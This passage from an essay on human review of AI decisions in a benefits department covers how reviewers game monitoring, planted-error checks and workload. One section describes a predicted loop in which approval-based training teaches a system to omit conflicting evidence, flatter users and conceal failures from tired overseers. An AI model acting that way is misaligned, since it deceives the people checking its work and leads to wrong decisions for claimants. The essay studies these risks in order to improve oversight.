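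The documented cases show that people can take a required action without making the judgement it is supposed to represent, which makes deliberate gaming plausible. But they don't show anyone deliberately deceiving a monitor. The students were trying to find the fault, and the hiring manager may have thought a glance was enough.

A quota for overrides could do more harm than no monitoring. Suppose the system gets 98 of every 100 claims right and the department expects each officer to override five. An officer who finds both mistakes must also overturn three correct decisions to meet the quota. An officer who picks five claims at random will, on average, correct 0.1 mistakes and overturn 4.9 correct decisions, reducing accuracy from 98% to about 93%. Judged by their override rates, both officers would appear to be exercising independent judgment.

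Gaming can also hide delegation completely. In the earlier example, officers delegated 200 of 1,000 decisions and signed 80% of those quickly, compared with 20% of the decisions they judged themselves. Suppose they learn that the department tracks signing speed, and they start waiting before they sign three-quarters of the delegated decisions they used to sign quickly. They now sign 20% of delegated decisions quickly, the same share as for the rest, and the total number of quick decisions falls from 320 to 200. If the department still uses the old error rates, it will estimate that officers delegate nothing, although they delegate as much as before.

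A department might notice a cluster of decisions just above the minimum time, but officers could then vary how long they wait. A check that uses planted errors is harder to pass without reading, because the officer has to find a particular contradiction. It becomes less useful if officers warn one another about the errors or learn to recognise which errors are planted.

### Systems that learn to be easy to approve

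A reviewer's approvals can affect the AI as well as the reviewer's own record. Developers train many models on human feedback and often judge agents partly by how users respond. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. A tired user approves a plan without examining it. The developer counts the approval as a success and trains the system to produce similar plans. The system learns to write confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, so the next user is even less likely to examine them.

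Suppose a benefits system can present the same recommendations in two ways. One version points out conflicting medical evidence, and officers approve 90% of its recommendations. The other omits the conflict, and officers approve 97%. Training that rewards approval will favour the second version, even if all the additional approvals are mistakes that officers would have caught had they seen the conflict. This can happen without the developer intending it, because the training rewards approval rather than correctness.

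The department could create a simpler version of the problem by using officers' decisions to check the system's accuracy. If the system gets five claims in a hundred wrong and the signing officer approves all of them, it will appear 100% accurate when checked against her decisions. Retraining the system on those decisions will then teach it to repeat the five mistakes.

The full loop remains a prediction. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred models that flattered them, and in which users rated conversations favourably even when the conversations drew them away from reality. They also cite agents that concealed their failures, and suggest that a model might learn which problems an overseer is unlikely to inspect. These findings make parts of the loop credible but don't show a deployed agent becoming easier to approve as its reviewers became less careful. Mitchell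 and colleagues propose looking for this by tracking whether an agent's style changes as users show more signs of fatigue. They also argue that developers should check approvals against independent measures of oversight before using them for training.

### Watching the reviewer or changing the job

Employers have practical reasons to monitor reviewers. Without testing them, an employer won't know whether a new interface or a smaller workload has helped, and without records it may be unable to satisfy a regulator. But monitoring can also make an individual responsible for a problem that the organisation created. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) lists insufficient time, poor interfaces and too little power to intervene among the ways human oversight fails, and warns against making the human a scapegoat.

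Whether the benefits officer can read every file depends on her workload. At 240 words a minute, she needs eight hours and twenty minutes just to read sixty 2,000-word files. If the department expects sixty decisions a day, she can't read them all in a normal working day, and logging her activity may only lead her to hide that she hasn't. With fifteen claims a day, she could read every file in just over two hours and spend the rest of her time on the difficult ones.

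Mitchell and colleagues recommend such changes alongside monitoring. Employers could remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, rotate people between tasks, make sure that reviewers don't benefit from approving the AI's output, and have them record their own decision before seeing the recommendation. Adding questions to the software will not make an officer more careful if she has no time to read the file. Chiodo and colleagues favour involving people at several points in the process over asking for approval at the end. This gives a person more influence, but they find that it also makes it harder to assign responsibility for the result.

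An organisation that can't afford real review can instead admit that the system decides. The ICO tells employers either to ensure meaningful human involvement for every candidate or to treat the process as automated and apply the legal safeguards. A department might let the system decide 45 routine claims a day and give an officer time to judge the other 15. For disability claims, it would first have to meet the stricter conditions on using health data. The arrangement also shifts some of the work to applicants, who would have to notice a mistake and ask for a human. People who are ill or urgently need money may be least able to do this.

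Where people do review claims, the department should first set a workload that allows them to read the files, and only then measure whether they do. It could use planted errors on closed claims to compare teams or working conditions, and keep the results out of individual appraisals. Officers have much less reason to hide how they work if a missed error leads to a shorter shift rather than a disciplinary meeting.
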